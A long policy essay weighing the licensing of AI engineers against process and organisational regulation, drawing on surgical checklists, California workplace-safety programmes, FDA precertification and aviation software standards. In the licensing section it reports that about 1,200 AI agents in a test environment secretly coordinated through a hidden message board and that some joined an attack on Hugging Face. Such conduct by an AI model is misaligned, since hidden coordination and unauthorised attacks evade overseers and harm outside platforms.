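Emma Logan, deputy president of the British Computer Society (BCS), has called for milder measures. She told a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026 that the AI industry needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). She compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, where practitioners have codes and oversight as well as technical skill, and said that professionals must sometimes challenge a decision even when it is awkward. But her practical proposals were about standards, training and independent scrutiny, and O'Sullivan does not report any call to ban unqualified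 people from the work.

Logan cited a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. Seven in ten put AI among their three biggest skills gaps. These answers suggest that people would enrol in a voluntary course, but they are little evidence of whether it would change their behaviour or reach those who most need it.

### Objections to licensing AI engineers

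Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that professional codes draw attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses. Developers can only do what their employers allow. If the company selling the triage model pays its managers by the number of hospitals they sign up before Christmas, a licensed engineer may catch one fault, but the managers will have the same incentive when the next version is due.

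Sharma agrees that companies have bad incentives, and thinks licences would change them indirectly. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so ordering them to do reckless work would become expensive. Mittelstadt's objection counts against relying on a licence alone. The same article suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, and asks for more attention to the ethics of organisations as well.

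The lack of agreed standards is a more serious problem. Bryan Choi, a law professor who has argued for treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, doubts that the idea suits AI engineers, because their field is new and has little consensus. Sharma replies that this is the reason to professionalise, because doing so would push engineers to agree. She adds that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can ban the worst practices long before its members agree on everything else.

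Her reply is convincing for some practices, since a profession can forbid testing a model on the same cases it was trained on without having a complete theory of AI. But a tribunal needs a rule before it can punish anyone, and experts disagree on the rules that matter most for frontier models, such as how much evidence of safety is enough for release. The ACM opposed the Texas software licence for much the same reason. A profession might write those rules in time, but until then a licence would mostly certify general competence, which staff at the leading laboratories already have.

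It is also unclear who would count as an AI engineer. Developing and releasing a triage model might involve a data labeller, a statistician, a doctor advising on symptoms, a product manager and an executive who sets the release date. The executive's decision could matter most, but no plausible machine learning exam would be aimed at executives. Small developers pose an enforcement problem. Sharma describes how the founder of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its product from free code and published papers without any real training in AI. The licence she proposes would make such a product illegal to sell, but enforcing it would still require finding the seller.

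Sharma's exemption for research could also leave some engineers at large companies unlicensed. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, began communicating without permission through a hidden message board. O'Sullivan reports that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were running in a test environment that had not been sold to the public. If the exemption covered a company's own laboratory, the engineers running the test would not have needed a licence. Sharma could fix this by requiring a licence for any work on a model that the company intends to sell, but the requirement would then apply to much of what AI companies call research.

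AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, argues that licensing software engineers would matter more as AI agents take over the coding, because one careless person with a team of agents can do far more damage than a junior programmer fixing bugs by hand. He expects engineers to become like American architects, who usually spend more than ten years getting a licence and design buildings for others to construct. Engineers would write the specification and check the result, while agents would write the code.

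Engineering licences usually require years of supervised work, but companies may stop hiring beginners if agents can do their jobs. The head of engineering at one small company told Bellack that he could cut his team of ten to three or four. Architecture firms keep junior staff even though they cost the firm more than they bring in for several years, and let them work up to detailed drawings under a licensed architect's supervision. Software companies could do the same, but most would need a reason to accept the expense, such as a legal requirement for licensed engineers.

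The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking the work. An engineer who had to approve 200 code changes from AI agents in a 40-hour week would have at most 12 minutes for each. The engineer would soon need other AI systems to do the checking, and the signature would then mean that the engineer trusts those systems. Someone would have to decide how good those systems must be, and that would be a tool requirement.

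### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of what a licence could do for employees. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

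OpenAI said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

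The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to the press about models that would be harder to monitor, and wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as the work went on. Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he had told his managers what he was doing and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

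Wang's case involved an executive's inbox, which she could access for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI repeatedly denied this. Without the messages and the policies in force at the time, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

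Sharma's claim about refusal hardly applies here. None of the three described refusing to build or release anything, and Wang might not have counted as an engineer. Another part of Sharma's proposal is more relevant. She thinks professional rules could let engineers share information about serious risks outside their companies, and points out that the American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain. If a professional rule had allowed AI engineers to discuss safety incidents with an independent auditor, Korbak could have cited it.

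Licensing might not have saved his job. Professions also have strict duties of confidentiality, and the dispute was largely about whether the three had broken the company's confidentiality rules. A licensing tribunal could usefully have examined the messages and published a finding, but its role is to decide whether someone may keep a licence. It can't order an employer to take the person back, and OpenAI could still dismiss a licensed engineer it no longer trusted. To prevent that, the law would also need to protect the engineer's employment.

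The three researchers made a simpler request, that OpenAI clearly set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this quickly and without any change in the law.

Another episode at OpenAI fits Sharma's idea better. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the dismissals and asked for answers by 13 November. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also said that OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

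If that account is right, the employees saw the danger but lacked the power to stop the work. A licensed engineer in responsible charge of testing could have refused to sign until the monitoring was in place, provided that the profession required monitoring and the law required a signature before such a test. Both requirements concern how the company runs its tests, so a law could impose them directly on OpenAI and let it choose who signs. However, an unlicensed employee would have less to lose by signing without the monitoring in place.

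### The FDA's attempt to certify software firms

If organisations cause the problem, as Mittelstadt argues, a government could certify the organisation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried this with medical software. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and the FDA normally reviews devices one by one. Such reviews suit a hip implant, which stays the same for years, better than an app that its maker updates every month.

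In 2017 the FDA chose nine firms, including Apple, Samsung, Johnson & Johnson and the diabetes non-profit Tidepool, for a pilot scheme called precertification. It planned to assess each firm on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A firm that did well could put lower-risk software on the market after a shorter review or none, and the FDA would then monitor how the software performed in use.

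The legal basis was doubtful from early on. In 2018, Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues asked the FDA what authority it had to treat some firms' products differently. The agency ended the pilot in September 2022, and its final report concluded that it could not run the scheme under existing law. Congress had required it to evaluate devices, and a favorable assessment of the manufacturer could not replace that evaluation. To stay within its powers, the FDA had tested the approach through an existing route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, but few of the participants' products were suitable.

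The pilot therefore failed before anyone could learn whether firms with good appraisals made safer software. That question matters because a firm with a good safety culture can still release a bad triage model, and a "proactive culture" is easy to fake during an inspection. A certification scheme for AI companies could start with the FDA's five headings, but it would need a statute that lets the regulator act on the result and a way to compare certified firms' later failures with those of other firms.

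### Certifying the people who check AI

Britain has applied the same choice between people, process and organisations to AI auditors. The British government treats auditing as part of AI assurance, its term for the ways of checking whether an AI system works as its maker claims. A hospital buying the triage model could pay an outside firm to test it for missed emergencies. But anyone can set up as an AI auditor, and the hospital may be no better at judging the auditor than at judging the model.

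The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). Professional certification would test individual auditors, so that a hospital could look for a certified person. Process certification would approve a particular way of checking a model, such as a fixed procedure for comparing its errors in old and young patients. Under accreditation, an official body would check that an auditing firm had competent staff and sound methods.

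The department chose to start with people because certifying a method or accrediting a firm requires a technical standard to judge it against, and standards for AI assurance were still immature. It planned to form a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills an auditor needs, as steps towards a professional certificate. The BCS now leads that consortium, so Logan's speech in Edinburgh partly described work already under way.

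Starting with auditors makes more sense than starting with engineers. Far fewer people audit AI than build it, and an auditor's main product is an opinion, whose value depends heavily on the auditor's skill and honesty. The missing standards are still a problem, because examiners will struggle to mark an exam if they can't say what a good audit looks like. General skills are easier to test. For example, candidates could be asked to show that a sample of 50 patients is too small to reveal a fault that affects one in a thousand, a skill they would need whatever methods the field later adopts.

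The certificate would also be voluntary, at least at first, and software professionals have mostly ignored voluntary certificates. Auditors may be more likely to want one because they sell their judgement to outsiders. Logan said that company boards, investors and governments were asking for assurance about AI. If enough of them insisted on certified auditors, auditors would need the certificate in practice even if no law required it.

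A certified auditor still needs access to the system. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it in, and Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end that work or give auditors much less access. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitments. But an auditor who depends on the company's permission has a reason to soften criticism, and certification does not remove that reason. Rules about who may evaluate a model, such as the qualifications in the EU's code of practice or the licensed verification bodies that some American legislators want, will do more if they also require the company to give evaluators access.

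## Ontario's surgical checklist and California's workplace safety programmes

Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses already need licences, so a compulsory checklist in the operating theatre can show what a process requirement adds to a personnel requirement. Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010. California has made employers write safety programmes for their own workplaces since 1991. Researchers measured deaths or injuries in both places, but hardly anyone has measured them for engineering licences.

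### The checklist and the eight-hospital study

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the place to cut. They also ask about allergies and check that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

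Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of complications such as infections and heavy bleeding fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The WHO estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication.

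The eight hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local researcher in charge, a full-time data collector and managers who had agreed to support the project, and the lead researchers visited every site. The study also had no comparison group. Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year so that general improvements in surgery would have little time to affect the results, but staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

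It is hard to tell which part of the checklist helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. At one hospital, the share who got antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 per cent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, as would be expected with more timely antibiotics. At another, staff already took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients and that share did not rise with the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The introductions and briefings may have helped there, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

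The evidence on deaths was also weaker for rich countries. In the four hospitals there, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in complications at those hospitals, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent, was much less likely to be due to chance.

### Ontario requires hospitals to report

In July 2010 Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* traces the ministry's interest to earlier work by Peter Pronovost on catheters, in which infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Each Ontario hospital counted its own checklists, typically by having a nurse record whether the team had completed one, and the ministry did not send anyone to watch operations.

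Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals, nearly all that perform surgery in the province, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period before it adopted a checklist with a three-month period afterwards, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. The hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that.

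The study can't establish that the checklist did nothing, though many people have read it that way. Its estimate was compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. If the checklist caused the measured fall of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,370 patients treated afterwards, which would be a worthwhile benefit from such an inexpensive measure. The study is fairly convincing evidence that deaths in Ontario did not fall by nearly half, as they had in the eight hospitals.

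### Why Ontario did worse

One possible reason is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the hospitals' compliance figures. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only among those patients. But staff probably skip more items when a patient arrives in critical condition, so incomplete checklists would be associated with more deaths even if the checklist had no effect. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of bias explained much of the Dutch pattern.

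Ontario may also have introduced the checklist badly. The province did not require formal team training, which had accompanied the checklist in several of the studies that found large benefits. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, and training has not always reduced deaths elsewhere. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate there was 0.9 per cent in the year before and 1.0 per cent in the year after. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent.

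The earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit, because hospitals that volunteer for research are probably keener than average and journals are more likely to publish successes. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. If just those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked impressive. Urbach and colleagues avoided this problem by including almost every hospital, though they too had no comparison group. They also took complications from administrative records, which miss some that a trained data collector would find but are less likely to miss deaths.

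Ontario's patients were healthier on average, since about 60 per cent had day surgery, but that does not explain the gap between Ontario's results and those of the eight-hospital study. Ontario patients who stayed in hospital started at about the same risk as patients in that study, and their death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

Haynes and colleagues found a large effect even though they began collecting their second set of data in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues' results changed little when they tried longer and shorter periods. Teams might still need more than a few months to change their habits, and the best evidence for a slower benefit comes from Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study by Ramsay and others that covered all admissions to Scottish acute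 hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Deaths after surgery were 36.6 per cent lower after the checklist came in. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the reduction.

The checklist probably helps most where teams have been leaving out something important, such as timely antibiotics, and where someone makes sure they start doing it. Ontario's figures can't confirm this. The province knew how many checklists its hospitals said they had completed, but the study had no record of whether patients then got antibiotics on time more often.

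### California makes employers plan

California's rule leaves much more to the organisation. Since July 1991 every employer in the state has had to "establish, implement, and maintain an effective Injury and Illness Prevention Program". The programme must name the people responsible for it and set out how the employer will find and correct hazards, investigate injuries, train workers and make sure they follow safe practices. According to the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, employers must look for hazards when they set up the programme and whenever they introduce new substances, processes or equipment. The same rule applies to a bakery and a foundry, and each must identify its own hazards.

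The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, checks the programme when it inspects a workplace. It inspected about 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000, so it would have needed at least 70 years to visit them all. The fines for breaking the programme rule were also small, averaging $125 according to ISHN's *What’s so scary about I2P2* (2012).

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) wrote the first evaluation of the rule, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, for the research organisation RAND. They did not find that California's rate of workplace deaths improved relative to other states after 1991. They put little weight on this comparison because so many other things affect a state's injuries, and concentrated instead on workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected, mainly in manufacturing, transport, wholesale trade and health care.

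Inspectors found a breach of the programme rule in about a quarter of inspections. In two-thirds of those cases they cited only the general duty to have a programme, usually because the employer had nothing in writing. Cal/OSHA's leaders told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether the document existed. After 20 years, employers receiving their first inspection were no more likely to have a written programme.

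Lacking a written safety programme was a poor sign of danger. In two of the three datasets, employers cited only for this had better injury records than employers not cited under the programme rule. Most of those cited only for lacking a written programme were quite small, non-union businesses receiving their first inspection. Employers cited for a specific failure, especially in training workers or investigating accidents, had worse records than the rest.

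The change in injuries after an inspection also varied with what the inspectors cited. In the October 2011 draft of the evaluation, citing an employer only for having no written programme had no effect. When inspectors cited specific failures during visits that an accident had not prompted, injury rates fell by an average of 22 per cent in the following year. After citations for poor training, they fell by 44 per cent. But inspectors cited specific failures in only 5 per cent of inspections. If injuries fell by 22 per cent at 5 per cent of workplaces and nowhere else, the average fall across all inspected workplaces was about 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011).

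These figures are less reliable than they look. The falls appeared in data employers reported to the federal government, but not in California's workers' compensation records, which had large gaps. An inspector who looks closely at training probably also finds more unguarded machines and blocked exits, and fixing those could explain some of the improvement. When RAND published the final evaluation in January 2012, Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large", according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

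Inspectors were still having trouble more than a decade later. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) examined 15 inspections that followed complaints. In seven, the inspector cited no breach of the programme rule and the file contained no complete evaluation of the programme. In one case involving a worker's death, it was "common practice" to operate equipment unsafely, according to interview notes, but the file contained no assessment of the employer's programme. A few months later another worker died at a different site run by the same employer, and Cal/OSHA then cited the programme. Some managers told the auditor that inspectors do assess programmes without writing it down. In 2023–24, 32 per cent of the agency's posts were vacant.

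### Random inspections

RAND could not easily separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it. Inspectors often visit after an accident, when a workplace's injury rate is unusually high, and that rate would probably fall the next year even without an inspection. But from 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used those visits to estimate the effects of inspections.

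They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' safety logs because inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected firms than at the others (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (8.3 to 51.3 per cent). They found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

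In the same testimony, Levine compared the study to a clinical trial of a new drug, which slightly overstates its rigor. Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random from a list, but the researchers did not have that list, so they had to find similar firms themselves for comparison. Some of those firms might have been on the list but not been inspected because an inspector decided not to go. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

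The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, gives the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 3 per cent over four years at the workplaces chosen for inspection. Inspectors never reached a fifth of those workplaces. After allowing for that, the effect of an actual inspection was about 4 per cent, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if inspections had no effect.

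The larger study suggests that 9.4 per cent is too high as a general estimate, but 3 per cent may be too low. Inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The federal study took its outcomes partly from OSHA's own data, so better record-keeping after an inspection might have hidden some of the improvement. Preventing even 0.8 injuries is a fair return on an inspection that cost the government about $3,400, although employers also had to pay for any repairs.

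Every firm in the Californian study was subject to the same safety rules, including the one requiring a prevention programme. If an inspection reduced injuries, the rules alone had not led employers to do all they could to prevent them. The study cannot separate the effect of the programme requirement from that of rules on specific hazards, because inspectors enforced both on the same visit. It also does not measure how much employers improved safety beforehand in case an inspector came.

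### Pollution plans and quality standards

Compulsory planning seems to have worked better for toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk, without prescribing equipment or setting pollution limits. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared plants under these laws with others in a sample of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that had to plan cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, found a similar increase in prevention work among plants owned by large companies in states with compulsory planning.

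Both studies rely on factories' own reports of their releases, and states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. Still, a factory has its own financial reason to take this planning seriously. If it finds that a tenth of its solvent is evaporating from open tanks, covering them saves money as well as reducing pollution. A safer machine can also lower an employer's insurance premiums, but the saving may be smaller or take years to appear.

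Some firms adopt management procedures even when no law requires them. ISO 9001 is an international quality management standard that requires firms to document how they work, check that they follow their procedures and correct problems. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. A 2008 working paper version also reported that sales, jobs and pay grew faster at the adopters that survived. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

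This is weak support for making such standards compulsory as a safety measure. Firms that choose ISO 9001 may already have better managers or bigger customers, and matching them with other firms on size and industry can't fully remove that difference. The standard is also about quality rather than worker safety, so a firm could follow it closely without reducing injuries.

### When to let firms write their own plans

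Coglianese and Lazer, who sorted rules by the stage at which they intervene, also explained when a government should make firms plan for themselves. If firms are alike, the regulator can work out one good method and require everyone to use it. If the regulator can measure results easily, it can set a target and let firms choose the method. Planning requirements make most sense when firms differ widely and results are hard to measure.

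Operating theatres are similar enough for one list of 19 steps to suit most of them, but a detailed list for all of California's employers, from bakeries to foundries, would be enormous. Results are hardest to measure where the harm is rare, because luck alone can keep a chemical plant free of explosions for 30 years. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how American chemical companies deal with this through their trade association's programme, Responsible Care. The programme requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about the dangers. Standards for aircraft software and the safety frameworks that AI developers publish rely on similar reasoning.

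The theory also depends on how closely the firm's interests match the public's. A firm knows its own operations better than any inspector, and a planning requirement is meant to use that knowledge. The firm has good reason to plan honestly if safety also saves it money, but if safety is expensive, it can use the same knowledge to write a plan that looks thorough and changes nothing. The regulator then has to judge whether the plan is good and whether the firm follows it, which takes more skill than checking that a machine has a guard.

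Governments can reduce this problem by requiring firms to carry out their plans and by specifying what the plans must contain. California did both, but inspectors still often checked only the document. Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that inspectors keep looking for specific hazards but use each one to test the programme. An inspector who found an unguarded saw would ask the manager how it had stayed unguarded despite the programme, and would require the employer to fix both the saw and the programme. British inspectors do much the same with the risk assessments that employers there must make. This approach would make each visit longer, so Cal/OSHA would inspect even fewer workplaces unless it hired more people.

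## Aviation software standards and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators judge new flight software largely by how the company developed it, because airliners crash too rarely for them to judge it by its accident record. The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It is a process requirement, like California's safety programmes, but it specifies far more of the work. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets its regulations. Companies may propose another way, but those that choose DO-178C must follow every part that applies.

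### Levels, objectives and evidence

Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess what would happen if each system on the aircraft failed or acted when it should not. Software is assigned a level from A to E based on the worst effect it could contribute to. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that this level determines how rigorously the company must develop and test the software. The standard lists these requirements as objectives.

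| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines an independent check as one done by somebody who did not produce the item. Level A has nine more objectives than Level C but requires 25 more independent checks. If engineers underestimate a hazard at the start, the software will get less scrutiny at every later stage.

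The developer must plan how to meet each objective, do the work and keep evidence of it. Much of this evidence links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code. An auditor can then trace a requirement to a test result, or a piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

Suppose a function should push an aircraft's nose down only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which only one condition fails, a different one each time. If the software passes, its logic matches the requirement. But the tests don't show whether the sensor reading is correct, or whether pushing the nose down is a good idea.

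### Tools that replace a human check

Developers do much of this work with software tools, such as programs that turn diagrams into code or measure how much of the code the tests have run. If a company relies on a tool instead of a person, a fault in the tool can let an error through. A companion standard, DO-330, therefore explains how to qualify tools. It is meant to ensure that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces, according to AdaCore, which sells programming tools for safety-critical software. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* states that a tool needs to be qualified only if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

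Tool qualification has five levels. A tool that writes Level A code needs the highest, because a fault in it could put an error directly into the aircraft's software. A tool that only checks code usually needs one of the lowest two, because it might miss an error but can't introduce one.

The same principle could apply to an engineer who uses one AI system to review code written by another. Either a person would have to check the review, or the company would have to show that the reviewing system was as dependable as a human reviewer. Showing this would be difficult for a language model, because nobody can write a complete list of requirements for how it should behave.

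### A good safety record with several causes

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) states that FAA certification played a major part in an "exemplary safety record". Over five years, airlines worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years.

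It is hard to tell how much of this is due to software standards, because other safeguards also improved after the first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982. Airliners carry spare sensors, computers and hydraulic systems, so one failure rarely brings them down. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can then order every airline to make the same repair. There is also no obvious comparison group, since nearly all makers of modern airliners use the standard.

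These protections can also hide each other's failures. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in a spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. If the airline had repaired the aircraft after that flight, the accident statistics would not have shown a problem with the software.

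### What MCAS did

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

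On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

### The hazard assessment

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, reports that the company rated this hazard as "major" in normal flight. That rating is for a rare failure that might reduce the pilots' control or add to their work, and it ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

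Boeing tested its judgement in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to diagnose the MCAS fault amid several other warnings.

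The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, correct it with the switches on the control wheel, and follow the runaway-stabiliser checklist if it kept moving. The engineering blog Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's observation that Boeing considered several false activations no worse than one. That would be true if the pilot fully corrected each movement before the next, but the Lion Air crew did not fully correct the last few.

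For rarer flight conditions, Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met this target partly by assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. This allowed MCAS a failure probability of up to 1 in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach was not standard in the industry. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating whether a system was reliable enough.

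### More authority from one sensor

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because flight tests had shown that the aircraft handled poorly as it approached a stall. Boeing also raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees a second, a 2.5-degree movement takes about 9 seconds. The first automatic movements on the accident flights lasted 9 and 10 seconds.

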